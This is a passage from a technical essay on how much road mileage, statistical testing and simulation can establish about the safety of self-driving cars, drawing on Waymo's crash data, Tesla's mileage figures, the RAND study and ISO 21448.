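| Fleet mileage | Failures per new type | Miles per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million a week | 3 | 690,000 |
| 20 million a week | 21 | 990,000 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.04 million |

The larger fleet finds each fault sooner but then repeats it many more times before the repair is ready. In this invented example, no fleet, however large, could average more than 1.04 million miles between failures without faster repairs. Cutting the repair time to five weeks would help the larger fleet more than any further growth, raising its average to 1.9 million miles. A temporary restriction, such as Waymo's decision to keep its cars off faster roads when flooding was likely, can have the same effect if it is imposed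 quickly.

Expanding into new places also adds types. Brady and colleagues show that in a program built from separate components, the least tested ones can cause most of the failures. Suppose a company has tested its cars for 100 million miles in one city and a million in a new one, with the same k in both and no faults in common. Even if only 10% of its driving is in the new city, about 92% of its failures will happen there.

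A floor in the failure rate can be hard to see in published averages. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* describes systems whose early failures die out and leave a constant failure rate, while the cumulative average keeps falling. Suppose a fleet has 100 failures in its first 10 million miles and then exactly one per million miles. Its cumulative rate would fall from 1.9 per million at 100 million miles to 1.09 at a billion, a drop of 43%, even though the cars stopped improving after the first 10 million. Developers should therefore judge progress by recent failures and recent miles.

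### From mileage to dates

To forecast with the model, we need to know how fast a fleet's total mileage grows. The table assumes perfect repairs, an unchanging world and a power law that continues indefinitely. In one scenario, the fleet's total mileage doubles every year. In the other, the fleet drives the same number of miles each year, equal to its total today.

| β | Years for a tenfold gain, total doubling yearly | Years for a tenfold gain, constant annual mileage | Gain after ten years of doubling |
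|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 3.3 | 9 | 1,024-fold |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 17 | 256-fold |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 99 | 32-fold |
| 0.8 | 16.6 | 99,999 | 4-fold |

At high β, a fleet can't keep growing exponentially for long enough to make a heavy tail manageable. At β = 0.8, the fleet with the invented log would need to drive 20 trillion miles for a tenfold gain. In its last year of doubling, it would drive about 10 trillion miles, roughly three times what all vehicles in the United States drive in a year.

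Failures per mile can fall while failures per year rise. If cumulative mileage doubles every year, annual mileage also doubles, and failures per year are multiplied by 2^β. They stay nearly constant when β is near 0, but grow by 41% a year at β = 0.5 and by 74% at β = 0.8. This fits Koopman's observation that scaling up brings more trouble with edge cases. It also means that news stories about robotaxi failures can become more common even as failures per mile steadily fall.

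### Musk's ten billion miles

In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that safe unsupervised driving would require roughly 10 billion miles of training data because of reality's "super long tail of complexity". CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) quotes the statement and notes that Tesla's customers had driven nearly 6 billion miles with its supervised system by the end of September 2025. According to Electrek, Musk had earlier suggested that 6 billion would be enough.

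Tesla's fleet had passed 10 billion miles by early May 2026. Carscoops reported that the fleet was adding about 29 million miles a day, but that an unsupervised version still seemed far off. Tesla did run some robotaxis without supervision. They had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles by 22 July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*) and a million by early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). In December, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but this total may include supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

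The repair model does not predict a threshold at 10 billion miles. Going from 6 billion to 10 billion miles would reduce the residual failure rate by 40% if β is near 0, by 23% at β = 0.5 and by 10% at β = 0.8. Even with a light tail, 10 billion miles would be enough only if the failure rate at 6 billion was less than 1.7 times the acceptable level. Musk did not state an acceptable level, so nobody could check whether the cars met this condition.

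Waymo's record is also evidence against a universal mileage threshold. By July 2025, the company was running a commercial driverless service even though its system had driven only about 100 million miles, a hundredth of Musk's figure. Waymo operates in selected cities and uses remote assistance, so it doesn't need to handle every situation that Tesla's customers meet around the world. Tesla's robotaxis also serve selected cities, and the growth in their mileage reflects how many cars the company chose to deploy rather than how often the software would fail elsewhere.

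Supervised miles also differ from miles in the model. As with disengagements, a driver who brakes early can hide a failure, and developers can repair only the faults they notice. Tesla's published collision rate for supervised driving, one major collision per 5.3 million miles according to Electrek, reflects the drivers' corrections, so it doesn't show how often the software would have failed without them.

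By November 2026 the total had reached 27.5 billion kilometres (about 17 billion miles), according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里* (2026). If that figure counts the same kind of driving as the earlier ones, the total has been growing about 2.6-fold a year. At that pace, with perfect repairs, cutting failures tenfold from the November level would take about 2.4 years if β is near 0, 4.8 years if β = 0.5 and 12 years if β = 0.8. If the fleet instead kept to its average daily mileage since May, the same reduction would take about 11 years if β is near 0 and 120 years if β = 0.5.

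## What road miles can establish

Road miles help developers find faults, and they can also be used to measure how often a finished system fails. To measure that rate, the developer stops changing the software, keeps driving and counts the failures. Rarer events take more miles to measure, and deaths are very rare per mile.

### The zero-failure rule

If a fleet has serious events independently at a rate of λ per mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). This chance falls to 5% at about 3/λ miles, as in the 3/p rule for missing categories of driving scene. A fleet that drives that far without an event either has a true rate below λ or has had luck that occurs at most one time in 20. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the rate is below λ.

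*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applies the rule to deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing that a fleet's death rate is no higher takes about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries were about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so the same test for injuries takes only 3.9 million miles.

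One death during the test raises the requirement from 275 million miles to 435 million, and a second raises it to 578 million. Even a fleet with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would have only a 9% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death.

### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

A count of random events typically varies by about its square root. If human drivers would cause 100 deaths over some distance, a fleet that is 20% safer should cause about 80, give or take nine. The difference of 20 is about twice the random variation. For a fleet that is 5% safer, the difference is five and the random variation is nearly ten, which could easily hide the improvement.

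Kalra and Paddock calculate the required distance as

n = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842)/(λ₀ − λ₁)]²

where λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the fleet's true rate. The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring an improvement to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The table shows their results for a 20% improvement and for deaths at 5%. The other entries come from the same formula, which is only approximate when it implies few events.

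| True improvement over human drivers | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion miles | 3.1 billion | 1.2 billion |
| 20% | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 16 million | 6.5 million |

In December 2025, the software researcher Derek Jones objected to the RAND study's timescales in a mailing-list discussion with Koopman and others. In one of the study's calculations, a fleet of 100 cars needs 400 years to drive the required 8.8 billion miles. Jones pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day on 250 days a year, would need only 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability, replied that the study concerned whether to allow mass operation in the first place. He compared this to certifying a new airliner, where past statistics show that most types are safe but the regulator has to judge whether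 the new one will be.

### When the shape of the tail does not matter

Neither formula includes β or the number of situation types. As long as the software, the places and the traffic stay the same, each type contributes to the count in proportion to how often it causes failures. Without repairs, Koopman's two hypothetical cars, with 100 and 100,000 types of unsafe surprise, would each fail about 100 times in 100 million miles, give or take ten. The second car would reach that total even though most of its 100,000 types had not appeared.

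The shape of the tail matters when a developer applies the result somewhere else. Suppose a fleet has had 100 failures in its first city. If they belong to ten types with ten failures each, the developer can measure how often those ten situations occur in a second city and recalculate the rate. If 60 of the failures belong to types that occurred only once, the Good–Turing estimate is that types not yet seen account for about 60% of the failure rate. The developer can't adjust for the unseen types. If they are three times as common in the second city, the failure rate there will be 2.2 times as high, even if everything else is the same.

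A light tail doesn't guarantee a safe transfer either. A situation that never occurs in the first city, such as heavy snow, is missing from that city's count. A new season changes how often each situation occurs, and a new software version changes how likely the system is to fail in it. A larger fleet can also create problems that don't occur with a small one, as when many of Waymo's cars requested help at once during the San Francisco power cut.

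### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has by far the most published evidence on driverless crash rates. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences. The ranges account for random variation in Waymo's counts but not for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

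| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic volumes in the same areas. It covers passenger vehicles on surface streets and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. For a fair comparison, Waymo counts vehicles involved in crashes, rather than crashes, in both its own data and the benchmark, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the benchmark population.

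Waymo also raises the benchmark for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that are never reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious-injury crashes, and that benchmark would have to be more than six times too high before chance could explain the difference between it and Waymo's rate.

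The improvement varies widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Front-to-rear crashes therefore make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes but only 17% of the benchmark's, even though Waymo's rate of them per mile is just over half the benchmark's. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only such shares, so it can include companies that publish no mileage but draws no conclusions about rates.

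### Criticisms of the comparison

Much of this evidence comes from Waymo, although journals have reviewed the methods and the company publishes its data for others to check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made its own comparison over about 50 million driverless miles. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's rate of crashes that people would typically report to the police was 68% below the human rate. That rate includes crashes without injuries, so the 68% reduction doesn't contradict the larger ones above. According to Safe Home Alabama (2026), the institute also found that federal monitoring of automated vehicles needs improvement.

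In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman objects to comparing new robotaxis with a population that includes drunk drivers and cars more than 20 years old. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that partly addresses this objection. Property-damage claims were 88% lower and bodily-injury claims 92% lower than for drivers overall, and 86% and 90% lower than for drivers of recent cars. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference, but the study does not isolate sober, attentive drivers.

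Robotaxis travel empty between customers, so there are fewer people in them to hurt. Waymo points out that its injury counts include people outside the car, and that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as crashes that injured someone, so empty seats are unlikely to explain most of the drop in injury crashes.

The figures leave out freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them for a comparison. They therefore don't cover the type of road involved in Waymo's two recalls over closed lanes.

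Koopman also argues that a good average can hide what he calls risk hot spots. In his extreme thought experiment, American road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding robotaxi that has run a red light. Waymo's injury data show no such shift of risk onto people outside cars. Crashes that injure pedestrians are down 93%, and those that injure cyclists are down 86%. But illegally passing a school bus doesn't affect the crash rate unless the car hits someone, so crash data can't rule out hot spots that have not yet caused harm.

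### What is known about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for the result to be statistically meaningful. Its category of serious injury or worse includes fatal crashes, so at most three of the crashes in that category were fatal. Even if none were, 271.3 million miles would show with 95% confidence only that the fatal crash rate is below 1.10 per 100 million miles, which is slightly above the RAND study's benchmark. If all three were fatal, the upper limit would be 2.9.

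That benchmark is a rough guide at best. It counts people killed rather than vehicles in fatal crashes, and it covers every kind of road and vehicle in the country. The rate on city streets alone could be rather different.

The June figures also don't include a death in Dallas that August. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), a car hit a man, who then struck a Waymo vehicle in the opposite lane. Waymo counts any crash in which its vehicle is hit, regardless of fault, so this one would probably count if the company adds Dallas to its data. Dropping such cases because the robotaxi wasn't at fault would bias the comparison, since the human benchmark also includes crashes involving blameless drivers.

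Waymo also cites simulations of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations show that the software can avoid familiar kinds of fatal crash, but they don't measure how often it would cause new ones.

### Using evidence from before the test

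The zero-failure rule ignores what a developer knew about the car before the first mile. Bayesian statistics starts with a probability based on that knowledge and updates it as miles accumulate. Normally this requires a probability for every possible death rate, far more than anyone can justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a few statements about these probabilities. Of all the distributions that fit those statements, it uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the car.

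In their worked case, the developer aims to make cars 100 times safer than human drivers. Before road testing, an assessor is 90% confident that the cars have met this goal. The least favourable assumption is that good cars only just meet the goal and bad ones are only slightly more dangerous than human drivers, which makes the two hard to tell apart. The required mileage then follows in a few steps:

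1. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the cars are good.
2. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test must multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1.
3. Driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds by about e^((p − ε)n), where p is the human death rate and ε is the goal, a hundredth of p.
4. This factor reaches 19/9 after 69 million miles.

Zhao and colleagues give results for prior confidence of 10% and 90%. The same formula supplies the other rows.

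| Prior confidence that the cars meet the goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that they are no worse than human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts out 50% confident that the cars meet the goal needs almost the same mileage as in the RAND study. Prior evidence saves mileage only if it makes the goal more likely than not, and an assessor who starts at 95% needs no test. The size of the goal affects the mileage much less. If the goal were cars ten times safer than human drivers instead of 100 times, the 69 million miles would rise only to 76 million.

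The argument therefore depends mostly on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on tests in simulation, the record of similar systems, and verification of simple backup systems that can stop the car without machine learning. Such a backup is easier to verify than a learned driver, but it still has to recognise the danger, which is hardest in situations nobody anticipated. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) uses the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima to illustrate that safety assessments made before operation can also be badly wrong.

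The method is also very sensitive to a single death. Under Zhao and colleagues' assumptions, one death would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is this large because they allow death rates as low as one in a thousand trillion miles. After a death, the least favourable assumption is that good cars are nearly perfect, because a death in a good car would then be almost impossible. If the assessor could rule out rates below one in 10 billion miles, the requirement would be about 500 million miles, about a third as many. No road test could check whether good cars are that close to perfect.

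Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either lets the car proceed or intervenes. In a hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor makes four mistakes, two of them false alarms and two missed hazards. The paper shows that if a log records only that mistakes occurred, and not which kind, conclusions that look conservative may be dangerously optimistic.

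### New cities and new software

Waymo's results so far, from five areas that get little snow, suggest that its rate of common crashes carries over fairly well between cities. Its injury crash rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human benchmark varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, perhaps partly because police reporting differs.

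Evidence about serious crashes takes much longer to accumulate in a new city. Waymo described Atlanta as a clear illustration that its safety had held up, after 5.4 million miles there without a crash causing serious or fatal injuries. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 30% chance of having none. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, still without such a crash, which lowered that chance to about 15%. Atlanta's reductions in injury and airbag crashes are statistically significant, so they are better evidence for now.

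New software raises the same problem more often. Waymo combines data from all its software versions, which it says is normal in vehicle safety research, and relies on a separate review before each release. More than a third of its miles date from the first half of 2026, so the average reflects recent software. But at 4 million miles a week, its past rate implies one crash with serious injuries about every 23 weeks. A faulty release that tripled the rate would cause one about every eight weeks, and the company might replace it before anyone could detect the increase.

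Zhao and colleagues calculated how much weight to give earlier driving after a change of city or software. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death, enough for 95% confidence under the 90% prior. The number of further death-free miles needed in city B depends on how confident the assessor is that the car is at least as safe there. The same figures apply to a new software version.

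| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles needed in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of just 1% requires 19 million miles of driving. With 80% confidence, city B needs more driving than city A did, because the assessor no longer has a direct reason to believe the car meets its goal, only a comparison with A.

Beyond a certain point, more safe miles in city A can even lower confidence that the car is safe in city B. The worst case the assumptions allow is a car that is nearly perfect in A but unsafe in B. Each safe mile in A makes it more likely that the car is nearly perfect there, and nothing in the assumptions then makes it less likely that the car is unsafe in B.

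*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) avoids this effect with a stronger assumption, that the new version is probably no worse than the old one whatever the old one's true failure rate is. Adding an independent safety monitor might justify this assumption, because the monitor should only remove failures. Confidence in the new version then grows with the old version's safe miles, but only up to the probability that the change did no harm. If that probability is 90%, the new version still needs about 69 million miles of its own, however far the old one has driven. Waymo traced its school-bus violations to a new release, so a developer can't assume that an intended improvement is harmless.

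A developer can also expand gradually and make a smaller claim at each stage. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much further a fleet can drive before the chance of an accident exceeds an agreed limit. Safe driving extends this distance, which they call the confidence horizon, and a growing fleet uses it up faster. If past driving justifies another 100 million miles, a fleet driving 2 million miles a week has 50 weeks before its next review, and one driving 4 million has 25. Expanding this way limits the harm if the cars are less safe than human drivers, but it doesn't prove that they are as safe.

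### Rare events with many victims

A crash rate counts events, so it can miss a heavy tail in severity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robotaxi fleet has ten fatal crashes per billion miles, each with one victim, and that once in 10 billion miles a faulty software update reaches every car at the same time and kills 500 people. Such disasters would add only 1% to the number of fatal events, but they would raise deaths per billion miles from 10 to 60.

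After a billion miles, there would be a 90% chance that no such disaster had happened. The fleet would then appear slightly safer than human drivers, who cause 10.9 deaths per billion miles according to the RAND study, although its long-run death rate would be 5.5 times as high. Showing with 95% confidence that disasters are rarer than one in 10 billion miles would take 30 billion miles without one, or about 144 years at 4 million miles a week.

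A published average also becomes less reliable if severity follows a power law. Suppose the chance that an event kills more than x people falls as x^(−1.5). Estimating the average number of deaths per event ten times as precisely then takes about 1,000 times as many events, instead of the usual 100. An ordinary car crash has few potential victims, so a tail like this would have to come from events that affect many vehicles at once or from collisions with vehicles such as crowded buses or fuel tankers. Nobody has enough robotaxi data to estimate such a tail.

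Waymo's dashboard cannot show how many people a crash hurt, because it counts each crash once and classifies it by the worst injury. The company explains that federal crash reports give only the highest injury severity, so outsiders cannot use them to count victims.

Koopman (2024) questions whether safety is just the sum of all risks, because it is unclear what a near-zero probability multiplied by a catastrophic consequence equals. Miles are also the wrong measure of exposure to a faulty update, because each release creates one opportunity for disaster, however many miles the fleet drives before the next one. A company that sends each release to a small part of its fleet first can reduce the number of possible victims without estimating the probability.

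## What scenario tests and simulation can cover

Road testing is too slow to judge every new software release. Scenario tests save time by creating situations on purpose, on a closed track or in a simulator. A simulated car can meet a road worker with a stop sign a thousand times in an afternoon, but a person or a program has to come up with that scenario first.

### Known and unknown, hazardous and not

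ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, gives developers a framework for this work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) published the first full edition in June 2022 and has since marked it for revision. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) explains that the standard sorts driving scenarios into four groups. The table illustrates each group.

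| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car stops correctly at an ordinary stop sign | Developers know that the car slows down for floods but doesn't stop |
| Unknown | Nobody has tested a mattress in the lane, but the car would steer around it | The car would misread a road worker's sign, and nobody has found out |

Developers start by listing hazards and searching for triggering conditions, then change the system or restrict where it may drive. They test the known hazardous scenarios directly. For the unknown ones, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard recommends exploring real traffic and running a test fleet for a long time. Once developers discover a hazardous scenario, they can address it. They can argue for release once the remaining risk from known and unknown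 hazardous scenarios is acceptable, and they must keep monitoring the system afterwards.

Reichenbächer and colleagues note that the size of a group represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A developer could therefore remove most of the unknown hazardous scenarios and still leave most of the risk. This is more likely in simulation than on the road, where common scenarios tend to appear first.

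Whether a scenario counts as known also depends on who is classifying it. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) point out in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* that a manufacturer and a test laboratory may each have their own database of known scenarios. A software update can also change whether a scenario is hazardous, as Waymo's August 2025 release apparently did for stopped school buses.

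### What the standard requires as evidence

A developer first sets an acceptance criterion, such as at most one accident in a given distance. It then chooses validation targets, which are test results that would show the system meets the criterion. One of ISO's examples is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour.

Betschinske and colleagues work through the standard's example of an automatic emergency brake that sometimes brakes for no reason. The brake must not do this more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The same zero-failure rule that applies to deaths then gives the required test distance.

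The standard also allows a shorter test, because most unnecessary braking hurts nobody. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit is one injury per 10 million miles. If another car is close behind in 10% of cases, its driver fails to react in time in 20% of those, and half of the resulting collisions injure someone, then 1% of unnecessary braking leads to an injury. The system may therefore brake unnecessarily once per 100,000 miles. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 300,000 miles without unnecessary braking, instead of 30 million miles without an injury.

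*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) identifies serious gaps in this calculation. Several kinds of hazardous behaviour can cause the same injury, so if ten of them each reach the limit, the total is ten times the limit. The percentages also depend on the system. A car that uses motorways whenever it can will meet more trucks than one that avoids motorways, so a developer can't simply reuse figures from other cars.

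The standard leaves several important quantities open:

- **Risk:** Putze and colleagues found that the clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy never require a number, so a developer can assess every risk qualitatively.
- **Confidence:** The standard sets no minimum. Betschinske and colleagues report that its example uses 67%, at which a system exactly at the limit would pass one test in three. They say that 99% would require 4.6 times the distance, although their formula gives 4.2 times for an increase from 67%.
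- **Coverage:** According to Birkemeyer and colleagues, the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no measure of how many hazardous scenarios exist or how completely a set of tests covers them.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) recommends dividing the overall criterion into separate targets for each class of scenario. This makes known hazards easier to check, but developers can't set a target for a class they haven't identified, so for unknown scenarios they still need statistical evidence from something like ordinary driving. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten possible ways to reduce road testing, including simulation, and concluded that none could fully replace it.

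### Koopman and Wagner's objection

Finding unknown hazards one at a time works well only if a manageable number of them account for most of the risk. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, warn that triggering conditions may have a heavy tail, with many rare conditions together accounting for much of the risk. It might then be impractical for a developer to find enough of them to be highly confident that the car is safe, even if all the evidence so far suggests it is.

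One hypothetical test programme combines 10 billion simulated miles, 100 million miles of recorded driving to feed the simulator, and 10 million miles of road testing. If there were 1,000 types of hazardous situation, each occurring on average once per 100 million miles, about 368 of them would be absent from the recordings. Together, those 368 would occur about once every 272,000 miles, and simulating variations of the recorded miles might not produce any of them.

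Suppose the car handles every recorded type perfectly but kills someone in 1% of its encounters with unrecorded types. It would cause one death per 27 million miles, more than three times the human rate. The 10 million miles of road testing would still have a 69% chance of ending without a death.

Koopman and Wagner accept that some uncertainty will remain at release and set conditions for deploying despite it. Under their "positive trust balance" approach, a developer may deploy if it has good reason to expect acceptable safety, even though the margin of error includes unacceptable outcomes. The developer must have done as much validation as practicable, followed rigorous engineering practice, and built a strong safety culture. It must also use feedback from operation to reduce the uncertainty quickly. Koopman and Wagner explicitly reject the argument that a low standard at release is acceptable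 because later updates will fix the problems.

The feedback has to include near misses, because a company that waited for several fatal crashes would learn of the problem too late. In the example, the fleet would meet about 100 unrecorded hazards for every death, so a company that noticed most of them would have a warning long before it could measure a death rate. Waymo's school-bus citations were this kind of warning, since nobody had been hit.

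Feedback can help even if the tail is too heavy for the company to find every hazard. If near misses continued at a steady rate, each with a different cause, the company would know to slow its expansion, although fixing any single cause would achieve little. But the company can respond only to near misses it notices, and the public bears some of the risk while it learns. The proposal therefore seems more convincing for a small pilot fleet than for rapid expansion.

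### How rare-event simulation works

Simulation can measure the risk from a rare event much faster than driving can, provided that the developer knows how often the conditions for it arise. The usual technique is importance sampling:

1. Build a model of traffic that gives each possible scene a probability.
2. Find the scenes in which the system is likely to fail.
3. Simulate those scenes more often than the traffic model would produce them.
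4. Give each failure a weight, equal to the scene's probability in the traffic model divided by its probability in the test.
5. Add up the weights and divide by the number of simulations.

In an invented example, one in 1,000 cut-ins is abrupt, and the car collides in 10% of abrupt cut-ins and never in gentle ones. The true chance of a collision per cut-in is then 0.01%. In the second column of the table, the tester makes half the cut-ins abrupt, so each collision gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002.

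| 10,000 simulated cut-ins | Ordinary sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt cut-ins | 10 | 5,000 |
| Expected collisions | 1 | 500 |
| Weight of each collision | 1 | 0.002 |
| Expected estimate | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Typical error, relative to the true value | 100% | 4% |

Ordinary sampling would need about 5.3 million simulations to be as precise.

The method can go wrong if the tester misjudges which scenes are dangerous. Each gentle cut-in has a weight of about 2, so one unexpected collision among them would raise the estimate from 0.01% to 0.03%. If the tester had made only 1% of the cut-ins gentle, the weight would be about 100, and one such collision would raise the estimate to about 1%.

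*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the assurance company DNV, describes a 2026 method that limits this problem by always drawing some tests from normal operation. The method concentrates the other tests where a statistical model predicts that safe behaviour ends. DNV says it gave tighter upper limits on failure rates than ordinary sampling in simulations of adaptive cruise control and a drone. DNV also stresses that any such limit depends on the simulator and the assumed pattern of normal operation.

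### The gain in one highway study

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied importance sampling to complete driving systems. Each simulation had six vehicles on about 2 km of Interstate 80 in California. The system under test drove one, and neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic there drove the other five. About 500 numbers described each simulation, including the vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds, and 404 settings for how the other drivers behaved. A simulation counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a chosen threshold.

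O'Kelly and colleagues' program repeatedly simulated traffic, selected the most dangerous results, and shifted the sampling towards similar conditions. It learned to box in the test car and to make the vehicles behind it about 20% faster. They report that this produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling. The table shows their results at the strictest threshold for a system that relied mainly on laser scanning.

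| Method | Simulations in the estimate | Dangerous events per million | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 100,000 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| Importance sampling | 100,000 | 19.8 | 8.9 |
| Ordinary sampling | 1,300,000 | 12.4 | 3.1 |

With equal numbers of simulations, importance sampling was clearly more precise. But the program had already used 500,000 simulations, in 100 rounds of 5,000, to find where to sample. If the researchers had used all 600,000 simulations for ordinary sampling, the standard error would have been about 4.6, roughly half that of importance sampling. The search would be worthwhile in this case only if they could reuse its results, for example to test later versions of the software.

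The gain was more convincing for a system that drove mainly by camera, where the search took only 20,000 simulations. At the strictest threshold, importance sampling was as precise as ordinary sampling with about 4.6 times as many simulations, even after counting those used in the search. At the loosest threshold, where dangerous events were more common, it was less precise than ordinary sampling. The advantage therefore depends on how rare the event is and how many simulations the search needs.

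The measure of danger also affected what the program found. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the car, which made sideswipes look more dangerous than front or rear collisions, so the search produced many sideswipes.

### Two difficulties in the "curse of rarity"

Liu and Feng argue that a "curse of rarity" is the main cause of the safety problem in automated driving. This combines two difficulties: dangerous events are rare, and driving involves a very large number of variables, such as the weather, the road layout, and the position, speed and intentions of everyone nearby.

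Engineers can often handle either rare events or a large number of variables alone. Importance sampling works for rare events when there are few variables, as in the cut-in example, and deep learning works with many variables when informative examples are plentiful, as in the board game Go. Liu and Feng's main point is that neither solution works when the two difficulties occur together, because rare events provide too few useful examples for deep learning and a large number of variables makes importance sampling unstable.

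The instability can arise when a tester raises the frequency of conditions that don't matter. Suppose a rare collision can happen only under one condition, which is present in 10% of encounters. Including this condition in half of the simulations reduces the number needed about fivefold. But if the tester doesn't know which condition matters, and also raises the frequency of four irrelevant ones from 10% to 50%, the weights vary so much that the method needs about 45% more simulations than ordinary sampling. With 20 irrelevant conditions, it needs about 4,000 times as many as ordinary sampling.

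Liu and Feng say this is why most tests based on importance sampling cover only short stretches of driving with few other road users. The highway study fits that description. Its simulations had about 500 dimensions, but O'Kelly and colleagues allowed only small changes to the other drivers' behaviour, partly to keep the weights stable.

Neither difficulty by itself means the tail is heavy. But if it is, a tester has to repeat the search for many kinds of failure, most of which nobody has described.

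### What the traffic model leaves out

Importance sampling can estimate how often failures occur in the traffic model, but it can't check whether the model matches real traffic. In the cut-in example, if 0.5% of real cut-ins were abrupt instead of the modelled 0.1%, the true collision rate would be five times the estimate. Running more simulations would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. Rare behaviour is also the hardest part of traffic to model, because the recordings contain few examples.

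A traffic model gives zero probability to any type of situation it leaves out. A tester can add a mattress to the simulated road by hand, but even if the car hits it every time, those collisions get zero weight and the estimated failure rate does not change. To weight them correctly, the tester needs data from outside the simulator on how often mattresses appear on real roads.

Crashes in situations that a simulator leaves out can easily outnumber the crashes it predicts. In the invented log from earlier, a fleet meets a new type of situation about every 167,000 miles. Suppose that a simulator covers every type already in the log and correctly predicts one serious crash per 100 million miles from them. If the car also crashes seriously in 1% of its encounters with new types, those encounters add six crashes per 100 million miles, which makes the true rate seven times the simulated one.

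Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed 159 articles on generating scenarios and found that every automated method left out something a real road could contain. The omissions are often ordinary, such as snow, gravel, motorbikes, yellow lane markings or a traffic light with a defective bulb. An expert can add such things by hand, but only after thinking of them, and the work doesn't scale well.

Tests can also miss failures in known types of situations. A tester usually tries a limited number of speeds and distances and assumes that the car behaves similarly in between. Betschinske and colleagues cite evidence that this assumption does not always hold. A car might pass a test at 40 mph and 45 mph but fail at 43.

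### Can generative simulators find the missing types?

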